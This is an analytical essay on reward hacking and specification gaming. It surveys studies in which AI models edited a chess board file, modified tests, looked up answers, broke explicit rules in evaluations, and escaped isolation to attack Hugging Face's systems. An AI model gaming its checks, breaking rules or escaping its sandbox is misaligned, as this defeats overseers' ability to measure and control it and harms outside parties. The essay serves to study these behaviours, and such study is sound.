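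To test whether their hide-and-seek agents could transfer what they had learned, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. The agents did somewhat better than the two comparison groups on three tasks, such as locking a box and returning to the starting point. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents with no previous training, although they had built shelters throughout their earlier games. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* concludes that the agents could not use this skill in another context without a lot of new practice.

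This comparison is limited because the researchers reset the last layer of the network before each task, so the agents could not simply repeat what they had done before. The researchers also did not test whether box surfing itself would transfer. Still, the result suggests that much of the agents' apparent knowledge of building was tied to one game.

Speedrunners carry ideas from one game to another. Hackaday describes a similar method in Super Mario Bros. 3, where players arrange objects to write values into memory and then use a pipe glitch to run those values as instructions. Murphy mentions that players in the tool-assisted community composed a single sequence of inputs that completes four different Mega Man games at once. Murphy's method also worked on several games with the settings he had developed for Super Mario Bros., but his program needed a new human recording for each game and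 retained nothing about the stomp bug that it could have used elsewhere.

Runners share their discoveries through videos, chats and online lists, so a new player can start from what others have found. Similarly, the hide-and-seek agents all used the same network, so a trick that one agent stumbled on during training could become available to the rest. Box surfing also built on the earlier use of ramps, since the seekers needed a ramp to climb onto the box. Unlike the agents, runners can pass on an explanation, which others can check and apply to a different problem.

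Sharing a glitch does not mean that everyone understands it, however. Forward and colleagues worked from a fan-made list of glitches in the first three Mario games and reproduced all but three without examining the games' code. For Super Mario 64, they could describe the probable causes of the glitches but lacked the skill to perform them. A runner can copy a difficult trick from a video with little idea of why it works. The fair comparison for an agent may be this runner rather than the few experts who read the code.

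The best evidence for the search reading comes from cases where conditions changed and the agent couldn't adjust. The Q*bert agent failed in most of its test games after small changes at the start, and the Alien agent kept hunting enemies after its protection had run out. An agent with a usable understanding of its trick should have done better at these points. The shelter task also supports this reading, but less strongly because of the reset layer.

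The lack of explanations is much weaker evidence that the agents were only searching for loopholes, because none of them had any means of giving one. An agent's first finding a trick by chance is also weak evidence, since people found the way past the Wind Waker barrier by accident too. The important difference came after the discovery, when the players who studied the upwarp did far more than any of the agents.

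Murphy's program is a less clear case of search. It had simulated Mario's bounce off the second Goomba before making the jump, so in a sense it predicted the exploit. But it made this prediction by running the game, whereas a player who understands the stomp bug can predict the bounce without trying it.

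## Language models that can say what was intended

GenProg, the evolutionary algorithm that passed its sorting tests with an empty list, had no information about sorting apart from those tests. The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had only the screen image and the score. Neither could have followed its designers' intent, because nothing in either program represented that intent.

Language models, by contrast, learn by predicting vast amounts of human text, which includes explanations of what people want from a sorted list or a boat race. A current model can say that an empty list is not a sorted version of 3, 1, 2. If it then games a sorting test, it can't be because it lacks the concept of sorting.

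Several other reasons are possible. The model may be able to state the intent when asked but not use it while working on the task. It may take the intent into account and use the exploit anyway. Or it may misjudge what people want in a particular case, as a new employee might. To find out which reason applies, researchers compare what a model does with what it writes before and after.

### Results from 2025

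METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an early count of reward hacking in June 2025. According to *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), METR found it in 0.7 percent of runs on its general tasks and in over 30 percent on research-engineering tasks. The models also showed awareness that their behaviour was not what users intended. Earlier in 2025, according to NIST, the US standards agency, METR had seen models modify the tests or the scoring code, or obtain the answers used to check their work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that the June report focuses mainly on OpenAI's o3 and that METR released only three of the coding tasks.

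The two rates differ by a factor of more than 40, so a single figure for how often models game their tasks would mean little. The finding about awareness is more relevant to the dispute over creativity. Recognising that nobody intended an exploit is a test of understanding that the boat and GenProg could not attempt. However, a model that condemns its own exploit afterwards may only be judging a record of the run, as it could judge another model's, so the condemnation doesn't show that it considered the user's wishes at the time.

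Early in 2025, Palisade Research had seven language models play chess against Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human. TIME reports that each model had a scratchpad, a text box for thinking before a move. In one losing game, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote there that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces to give itself a dominant position, which forced Stockfish to resign.

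| Model | Attempts to hack the game |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 37% of trials, successful in 6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% of trials, never successful |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Only after hints from the researchers |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | None without hints |
| o1, o3-mini | None |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried the hack after the researchers gave them hints. Some of the difference between the models must therefore have come from whether they thought of the hack or were inclined to try it, not from technical skill.

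Both models that tried without hints were early reasoning models, which their developers had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. But this training can't be the whole explanation, because o1 and o3-mini had it too and did not tamper with the game. Palisade suspected that OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. If so, the effect did not last, since Kouremetis and colleagues cite a Palisade figure of 88 percent of runs for o3.

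Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that the numbers were approximate because developers often change their models without telling users. Heavy demand also made DeepSeek's service unstable during the study, so R1 had less time to think than o1-preview.

### What reasoning training changes

In May 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues published a broader test with eight settings. In one, a model has to complete several tasks stored in separate files, but one file is empty. The model is told that a program will loosely check whether every task has an answer in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the checking program and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, a model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague.

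Some kinds of gaming show up only in a comparison. A customer-service model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its performance. Let a be the share of angry customers who don't get the link, and f the share of friendly ones who don't. The rate of gaming is then

max(0, a − f).

If a model left out the link for 40 percent of angry customers and 10 percent of friendly ones, its rate would be 30 percent. (These two percentages are invented.)

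In the programming settings, one of the tests requires a wrong output, so a correct program cannot pass them all. In a multiple-choice setting, the model reads in the prompt that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. It isn't obvious what the user wants in that case, and the researchers admit that some settings may be ambiguous. But they argue that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the task, which would be surprising if the instructions were too unclear to follow.

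To measure the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared four pairs of models, each made up of an earlier model and a version that its developer had trained further with reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases ranging from 32 to 170 percent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models.

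The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere. The developers had trained these models on coding problems, so they may have practised similar exploits during training. The earlier models also struggled to make progress in complicated settings such as the one with the empty file, and a model that can't do a task can't game it. Part of the increase therefore reflects greater ability rather than a greater tendency to take shortcuts.

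The trained models more often mentioned facts relevant to gaming, for example that an answer could score well without anyone knowing the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models noticed these facts more often or only wrote them down more often.

They also varied how much six models could reason before acting. Extra reasoning might help a model find an exploit or lead it to reconsider one, and both seem to happen. All six gamed their tasks more often with high reasoning than with low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. More reasoning made the Claude models record invalid sales less often, but made o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro do so more often. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with reasoning switched off.

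### Newer models

The models in these studies mostly date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. Kouremetis and colleagues tested 22 models, including much newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 23 security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. Each puzzle contains a hidden string, the flag, that a model is meant to find by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. The models could search the web, where people had published solutions.

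When the prompt did not forbid cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated on at least one puzzle, and 78 of the 210 successful runs involved cheating. Of the 167 instances of cheating, 161 involved web searches. This exploit takes little invention, because the model only has to look up someone else's solution. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles but solved only two of them without cheating.

These figures are weak evidence that the models disregarded what they had understood, since nothing in the prompt forbade a search. The runs with explicit rules are more informative. When the prompt listed the prohibited shortcuts and warned that using one meant automatic failure, the share of runs in which models tried to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent (43 of 506 runs, from 22 models with 23 puzzles each). For Claude Opus 4.8 it fell from 65.2 percent to zero. A stated intention therefore influences what many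 models do, but some still tried to cheat under the strict warning, and in seven instances a model referred to the rule in its reasoning before breaking it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied five models on its own security tests, which set rules about what a model may attack. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model attempted to cheat:

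| Model | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are lower bounds, because another language model looked for the attempts and may have missed some. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also describes a task that could not be solved because of a mistake in its set-up. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This was a much smaller incident than the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

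AISI's results complicate METR's finding about awareness. When asked about their behaviour, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, and AISI thinks this may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. In other runs, models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. A table of cheating rates may therefore not distinguish misjudging a rule from deliberately breaking it.

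Claude Opus 4.7, which sets how much reasoning it writes for each action, wrote none in 87 percent of the cases where it cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40 percent of cases.

Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship between a model's capability and how many exploits it produces. If exploits were a good measure of inventiveness, one would expect more capable models to produce more of them. NIST mentions an earlier study by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers in which more capable models generally cheated more, but that study's tasks were impossible to solve honestly, so a capable model could not show its ability any other way. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training substantially affect how often it cheats.

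### The airline ticket

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported its results on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra. Anthropic described one case from the airline part of the benchmark in two ways. In this part, a model deals with simulated customers and must follow a written policy. The policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, so when a customer asks for such a change, the benchmark counts only a refusal as correct.

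Opus 4.5 found a way around this. The policy allowed passengers to change cabin on any ticket, including basic economy, as long as they kept the same flights. It also allowed flight changes on tickets in the other classes. The model put these rules together:

1. Upgrade the customer from basic economy to a higher class.
2. Change the flights, which the rules for the new class allow.

The model wrote that this would cost the customer more but was "a legitimate path within the policy". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* also calls the solution legitimate and insightful, and praises the model's "creative problem solving". It explains that the benchmark marked the solution as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. It adds that finding clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

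Anthropic's system card, a technical report published with the model, is less favourable than the announcement, saying the behaviour conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy and led to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent. It also describes two things the announcement leaves out. The model sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one, on the ground that this was not a "modification". It could also downgrade the ticket again after upgrading the customer and changing the flights.

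These differences affect the verdict. An airline presumably sells basic economy cheaply because the buyer gives up flexibility. A customer who pays for an upgrade and keeps it has bought the flexibility back, and the airline may be happy with that. If the customer ends up in basic economy on different flights, the rule has achieved very little. U(b), the value of the behaviour to the people who wrote the policy, could therefore be high for the plain upgrade and low for the version with a downgrade. The announcement describes only the plain upgrade, which is easier to defend.

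Opus 4.5 lost points on the benchmark for doing something useful for the customer. An exploit has to score highly, as the boat in CoastRunners did while doing nothing its designers wanted. The model therefore did not game τ²-bench. At most it gamed the airline's policy, which was the specification in its prompt.

Anthropic corrected the airline section and sent its changes to the benchmark's makers. Opus 4.5's score then rose from 70.1 to 87.8 percent, though a footnote in the same system card gives the original score as 67.9. The loopholes don't account for the whole rise, since the corrections also fixed other faults and the older Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 63 to 77.9 percent.

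This case is much better evidence of understanding than the boat's loop. The model explained why the plan would work before carrying it out, and each step followed from a rule in the policy. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic rewrote the policy to say that it was meant to prevent modifications by any route, so the model evidently could use a statement of the policy's purpose. In the reasoning Anthropic published, however, the model checks what the policy permits and does not consider why the airline made the rule.

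The search reading looks weak here if "search" means stumbling on a gap by trial and error. It is stronger in Newell and Simon's broad sense of search, since the model went through its options until it found a pair that worked. The creativity reading has a good case because the benchmark's makers did not foresee the solution, it worked for the customer, and the model could explain why.

### Reasoning, recall or habit

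A model can arrive at an exploit in at least three ways. It may work out the exploit from the task and the available tools. It may recall the trick, or a similar one, from its training text. It may also take shortcuts habitually because reinforcement learning often rewarded similar ones.

Opus 4.5's written steps suggest that it reasoned its way to the idea. But travellers have probably shared tricks online for changing cheap tickets, so the model could have recalled the idea from its training text and reasoned only to check it against this airline's rules. Likewise, o1-preview could have recalled its approach, because its training text may well have included stories about people who win by tampering with a game.

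The best evidence for habit comes from training. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic attributes some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing of tests to training that rewarded it. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which reinforcement learning made models more sensitive to what a grader prefers, relative to what users or developers intend. But reasoning training also makes models better at reasoning, so the increases of 32 to 170 percent fit both explanations. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot separate the two explanations without access to the training.

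Each explanation predicts something different when researchers change the conditions:

| Change | If reasoned out | If recalled | If a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reason before acting | Fewer exploits | Little change | Little change |
| The loophole resembles nothing in the training text | Model can still find it | Model rarely finds it | Depends on similarity to rewarded exploits |
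| Developers remove accounts of the exploit from the training text | Little change | Far fewer exploits | Little change if training still rewards it |
| Developers stop rewarding similar exploits in training | Little change if reasoning stays as good | Little change | Far fewer exploits |
| The exploit is still possible but no longer helps | Model stops using it | Model may still try it | Model tends to keep using it |

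These predictions are rough because a model could reason silently or recall a general strategy instead of a particular trick. But the results suggest that the answer differs between models. The Claude models gamed their tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with some, which is hard to explain if they worked out each exploit in writing. More reasoning had its largest effect on OpenAI's models, so reasoning may contribute more to their exploits.

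Opus 4.7's lack of written reasoning is also weak evidence of habit or recall, since the model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down.

The most convincing test would use a loophole invented after the model's training and unlike anything that training rewarded. If the model found the loophole in a few attempts and avoided it when a small change made it useless, recall and habit would both be poor explanations. Outside researchers could build such a test, but only developers can check what training rewarded or train two copies of a model that differ in a single respect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest measuring how the exploit rate changes during training, since they don't know whether it rises suddenly or gradually.

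The three explanations can also combine. A model may get the general idea of tampering with a test from text, become more likely to act on it through training, and use reasoning to adapt it to the files at hand. It is then useful to ask whether the exploit would have happened without each of these.

### Whether the models want reward

Alex Turner, who publishes under the name turntrout, argues that the evidence so far does not show that a model seeks reward for its own sake when it knowingly games its tasks. In a 2022 essay, Turner had argued that reinforcement learning does not by definition produce a system whose goal is reward. Reward changes the system during training, and the resulting system may pursue something else.

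When later models began to game their tests, readers asked whether this refuted the essay. Turner replies that people use "reward hacking" to mean two different things. One is reward optimisation, in which a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. The other is specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. Turner considers nearly all observed cases to be specification gaming.

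Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may not want reward. Turner lists four things this sentence could mean. The model may use "reward" loosely for doing well, imitate what it has read about AI systems, want reward as a means to something else, or value it for its own sake.

Turner's main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led Claude towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02 percent. This is good evidence about that model in that experiment, but weaker evidence about later models trained with much more reinforcement learning. Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than it seemed in 2022. One reason is that language models already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce a tendency to seek it.

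To change Turner's mind, ordinary training would have to produce a system that interferes with the reward signal itself. The system would also have to choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, in more than 70 percent of cases across varied situations. Requiring both behaviours is sensible, because interference alone proves little. The GenProg program, for example, deleted the answer files without having any concept of reward.

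The two categories are harder to tell apart when a model is asked for a fast program and overwrites the timer. The timer could count as part of the reward function or as an instrument that feeds it, like the camera in the robot hand example. Turner's choice test avoids this problem because it depends on what the system gives up, not on which component it touches.

The note o1-preview wrote during its chess game mentions winning and the wording of the task, but not reward. This is consistent with a system that tries to complete the task as written. Such a system can find inventive methods with little regard for the user's purpose, even if it has no desire for reward.

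### "Cheating" and "knowing"

In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López reports that Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to how the chess study was described. Bergstrom thought it was "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it used the moves available to it, which included rewriting the board. López adds that the likelier explanation is that nobody had properly told the models to keep to legal moves. If they had broken an explicit instruction, that would be an alignment problem, meaning that the system does not act according to its creators' values and principles.

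The objection applies strongly to the chess study. The instruction was to win, and o1-preview took it literally in its note. People expect a chess player to move the pieces legally without being told, but researchers can't assume a model shares that expectation when that is what they are testing.

López's argument is weaker against the 2026 studies. AISI's tasks had rules, and the strict prompt in *Every Model Cheats* listed the forbidden actions one by one. Eight of the 22 models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating. By López's standard, those are failures of alignment.

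One reply is to define cheating without reference to the model's mind. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for NIST in 2025, Hamin and Edelman count a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, and do not try to establish whether the model understood it. They are concerned with whether a test measures what it is supposed to, and a copied answer spoils the measurement either way. AISI likewise uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive.

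Hamin and Edelman's definition of cheating works well for people who run tests, but it makes the word useless as evidence about the model. GenProg's empty list also counts as cheating under this definition. Anyone who counts cases this way and then concludes that models are cunning has switched to the everyday meaning of the word.

We can define "knowing" in a similar way. A model knows the intent if it can state it, apply it to new cases and act differently when the intent changes, whether or not it has any experience of knowing. Claude Opus 4.8 meets part of this standard, because it stopped cheating when the prompt spelled out the rules. A model that cites a rule and then breaks it has stated the intent but not acted on it. When people do this, we usually say that they knew the rule. But people normally remember a rule while breaking it, whereas a model can write a sentence that has no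 effect on what it does next. To test whether the sentence had an effect, researchers would have to remove or alter it and let the model continue from there.

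## Whether search without understanding can cause real damage

One of GenProg's candidate programs deleted the answer files without any concept of a file, and the files were gone all the same. That suggests an argument that understanding is irrelevant to the danger:

1. Some of the strategies that a system could try are harmful.
2. Search can reach a harmful strategy at a feasible cost.
3. The search gets feedback on enough attempts before anyone stops it.
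4. So a system can cause real damage without understanding what it is doing.

The first premise depends on what the system can affect. The worst the boat in CoastRunners could do was set itself on fire in a game, but a program with an internet connection and a password could do harm in many ways. The other two premises need evidence, because a harmful strategy may be too rare to find, or the attempts may be too slow, expensive or conspicuous.

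### Searches that worked without understanding

Bacteria provide the best evidence for the argument. In 2016 Michael Baym and co-workers built a plate 120 centimetres long and 60 wide to watch them evolve resistance to antibiotics. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters*, a review, explains the design. The plate has regions with increasing doses of the drug, under a soft layer in which bacteria can swim. The researchers put the bacteria in the drug-free region. When the food there runs out, only resistant mutants can spread into the next region, where food remains. In less than two weeks, the gut bacterium *E. coli* was growing at about a thousand times the dose of the antibiotic trimethoprim that normally stops it.

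*Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* reports a similar experiment with another drug. The first dose was twice what normally stops the bacteria, and each further dose was five times the one before. Bacteria reached the highest dose within nine days. Some of them tolerated more than 400 times as much ampicillin as their ancestor, or about 2,000 times as much in a repeat of the experiment.

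The gradient helps the bacteria the way the display that counted correct switches helped the hill climber. A mutation that lets a cell grow in the next region gives it an immediate advantage, so the bacteria never need several mutations at the same time. Baym's group found that bacteria often could not cross directly from no drug to a very high dose, but could when there was an intermediate dose.

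Search without understanding can cause real damage, since natural selection produces resistant infections that kill a great many people, but not every blind search could necessarily do the same. *E. coli* already carries a gene for an enzyme that can break down ampicillin, so a mutation that makes the cell produce more of the enzyme can be enough for resistance. Earlier evolution produced that gene, and a search that starts from random strings has nothing comparable to build on.

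Software is another case where search without understanding can easily do damage. In 1990 Barton Miller and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published the study that began fuzzing. They fed random characters to about 90 standard Unix programs, using essentially no knowledge of how the programs worked. On every version of Unix they tried, they could crash or freeze at least a quarter of the programs.

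Later fuzzers use feedback from the program they test. In 2014 Michal Zalewski, a security researcher, started his fuzzer with a text file that contained only the word "hello" and ran it on a program that opens JPEG images. The fuzzer changed the file at random and kept any version that made the program run code it had not run before. The program examined a file with the right first byte slightly further before rejecting it, so the fuzzer kept that file. Within hours the fuzzer had produced a valid image, although it had no description of the JPEG format. Each newly reached part of the code served as an intermediate step, as each region of the plate did for the bacteria. Böhme and Cadar (2020), in *Fuzzing*, explain that such feedback lets a fuzzer gradually reach deeper into the code.

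A crash that a fuzzer causes on a tester's computer does no real damage. To do harm with the bug, somebody has to turn it into an attack, which usually takes far more knowledge than finding the crash. A fuzzer does harm directly only if somebody runs it on a system that other people are using.

Researchers at MIT tried evolutionary search on part of the US tax code. They translated rules about business partnerships into a simulator, and the algorithm evolved sequences of transactions that reduced the tax due without attracting an audit. The audit rules also evolved to catch the schemes. The search found a tax shelter that the authorities already knew about, in which partnerships inflate the recorded cost of an asset so that selling it seems to produce no gain. The algorithm had no concept of tax, but the people who translated the rules had to understand them well.

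### What the next discovery costs

Fuzzing also provides the best evidence against the second premise. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs, but finding more bugs in the same time may require doubling the number of machines for each additional bug.

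They explain this by comparing fuzzing to drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back. Each ball is an input, and each colour is a bug. Let pᵢ be the probability that a random input triggers bug i. The expected number of different bugs after n inputs is then

S(n) = sum over all bugs of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Suppose a program has one bug that appears once in 1,000 inputs, one that appears once in 10,000, one that appears once in 100,000, and so on. The formula gives:

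| Random inputs | Expected number of bugs found |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.7 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.7 |

Each additional bug takes ten times as many inputs to find, because the search has already found the common ones. But a particular bug that appears once in 100,000 inputs takes 100,000 inputs to find on average, so ten times as many machines will find it in a tenth of the time.

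The exact number of inputs needed to find more bugs depends on how rare the remaining bugs are. If they were all equally rare, doubling the inputs would at first nearly double the number found. In the set of programs where Böhme and Falk could count known vulnerabilities, the data fitted very well a pattern in which doubling the inputs finds fewer additional bugs than that.

The researchers simulated huge numbers of machines by recording ordinary runs and dividing the times. This assumes that the machines would share their results instantly, so the estimate is optimistic for the fuzzer. For the network program Wireshark, they estimated that 64 machines would cover no more code in 45 minutes than eight would. But coverage jumped suddenly during their three-month run on another program, libxml2, so a search that has slowed down may speed up again.

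These results suggest that whoever searches first has an advantage. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds no new bugs in a month with 25,000 machines, then finds five with 2.5 million machines and fixes them. An attacker using the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would find at most five more. But an attacker may need only one bug, and a program nobody has tested still contains the common ones. The second premise is therefore quite plausible for neglected software, but much weaker for software that others have already searched the same way.

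### Enough attempts before anyone intervenes

Fuzzers also depend on making many attempts quickly, with little harm from failure. For one of their test sets, Böhme and Falk chose programs that could process more than 1,000 inputs a second, which allows over 21 million in six hours. Nobody could attempt a bank fraud that many times, but a fuzzer loses almost nothing when an input fails, and it can restart the program after a crash.

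To put this more exactly, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, somebody notices and ends the search with probability d. The chance of succeeding before being stopped is

p / (p + d − pd), which is roughly p / (p + d) when both numbers are small.

If one attempt in a million succeeds and somebody notices one failure in a thousand, the chance that the search succeeds before anyone notices is about 0.1 percent. Extra computers don't raise that chance, because they also bring detection sooner. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the detection rate stays the same, the chance is 91 percent.

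An attacker can often avoid detection by searching on a private copy, where d is zero, and using only the result on the real target. This works for software because the copy behaves almost exactly like the original. Bacteria make all their attempts in the real world, but they make billions at once and usually nobody is watching.

There is no such copy of a tax authority, a market or a court. A search can only use a simulation, and it may find mistakes in the simulation instead of weaknesses in the real institution. The algorithm that placed all its carbon atoms at one point scored well because its model was faulty. Similarly, a simulated tax shelter may work only because the programmers left out a principle that lets American courts disregard transactions with no purpose apart from avoiding tax. Some simulated schemes would also work in reality, as the rediscovered shelter shows, but somebody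 who knows the law has to check which ones.

So the third premise is often false for attacks on institutions. It is more plausible when the target is software, or when developers supply the attempts by training a model on millions of tasks.

### What understanding adds to search

Understanding makes each attempt more likely to work, while adding machines only allows more attempts. Suppose a program reaches faulty code only if a 32-bit number in the input has a particular value. Random inputs would hit that value about once in 4.3 billion attempts, which would take about 50 days at 1,000 attempts a second. Anyone who reads the code can see the value and enter it immediately.

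Finding the right number does not necessarily require anything like human understanding. Böhme and Cadar describe white-box fuzzing, in which a tool analyses the program and uses a mathematical solver to work through its possible paths. Such a tool could calculate the number without understanding what the program is for.

Language models can use more of the context, including comments, documentation and what programmers usually assume. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found old bugs that automated testing had missed. In one case, testing tools had run the faulty line of code millions of times. Running a line is not enough to expose an error that appears only under an unusual combination of conditions, and a fuzzer that looks for new code gets no signal when an input comes closer to that combination. A reader of the code can look for what the programmer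 assumed and construct an input that violates it.

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview did something the fuzzers had not done, but it doesn't show that the model is better at finding bugs in general. Fuzzers had been testing some of these programs for years, and people had fixed the bugs that fuzzers find easily, so any that remained were bound to be ones fuzzers had missed. A fair comparison would give both methods the same untested programs and the same budget, and count the bugs that only one of them found.

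The model read the code, guessed where it might have a bug, ran the program to check, and tried again if the guess was wrong. This is search in Newell and Simon's broad sense, but with far better guesses than a fuzzer's. Understanding can also help after a bug is found, since turning it into an attack requires a plan.

### Loopholes in simulated regulations

The MIT algorithm could search the tax code only after people had translated the rules for it, but a language model can read rules directly. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning would lead such a model to find loopholes in regulations without anyone asking it to look for them.

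The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 of them on real regulations in which people had found loopholes, and removed the amendments that later closed those loopholes, keeping them as an answer key. They invented another 20 systems with planted loopholes, and for the last 20 they moved the same loopholes to fictional worlds.

Each round of training worked as follows:

1. A model from the open Qwen3 family read the rules, the scoring scheme and any patches so far, and wrote several plans in plain language.
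2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched each plan to a fixed list of possible actions, worked out the consequences from written instructions, and gave the plan a score.
3. Reinforcement learning made plans like the best ones more likely.
4. The system wrote a patch against every loophole that had worked. A later plan that violated a patch got no reward.

On the real regulations, the model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the loopholes in the answer key, and about 91 percent of the strategies it found matched one of those loopholes. The researchers gave three methods without training the same number of attempts, and the table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

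| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans at once, no feedback | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting with the patches | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search, with a model writing the changes | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model found more than half of the real loopholes by writing many plans, and reinforcement learning added only about 7.5 percentage points. Most of the ability must have been in the model already. It may have recalled many of the loopholes, since the researchers took them from news reports, forums and policy documents that could easily be in its training text. In the fictional worlds, where recall should help less, reinforcement learning did worse than writing many plans at once.

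However, when Liu and colleagues trained a model only on the real regulations, its best version beat the models trained directly on the invented rules by more than 15 percentage points on both invented sets. The model seems to have learned a general skill that transferred to the invented rules, although picking the best version after the fact makes the advantage look larger.

In a simulation of American drug patents, the model found loopholes in roughly the order real authorities had dealt with them. It first found one that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court addressed in 2013, and later some that bills not yet passed would close. Liu and colleagues treat the last group as evidence that the model can go beyond enacted reforms. But people had debated these practices publicly, so the model could have read about them.

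The count of rediscovered loopholes may also be too high. In the airline ticket simulation, a single paragraph matched nine of the ten known amendments. Its recommendations included buying a ticket to a more distant city, getting off at the stopover, and taking several precautions against being caught. A model judged whether a strategy matched an amendment. It agreed with human judgements on 93 of 100 pairs, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may give too much credit to broad plans.

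Making penalties up to 20 times larger to discourage the loopholes delayed the first success but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. In longer runs on five of the systems, the model usually reached its best score early but kept finding loopholes through 100 rounds. Many later plans followed the wording of the patches while keeping the same basic trick.

The model often did not recognise the loopholes it had found, flagging only 37 percent of them as exploitative when the researchers asked it to criticise its own strategies. This supports a narrower version of the argument, in which a system needs to know a lot about rules but need not recognise that a plan defeats their purpose. The results provide little evidence about the third premise, because the simulator gave the model immediate feedback and no real agency could intervene. Liu and colleagues regard the results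 as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real economic harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents caused real damage. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without open internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Some agents escaped this isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private collections of code.

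Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

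Many had tasks that seem to have been impossible. OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 percent were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. A language model classified the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully, but the overlap suggests that the reports differ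 mostly in emphasis.

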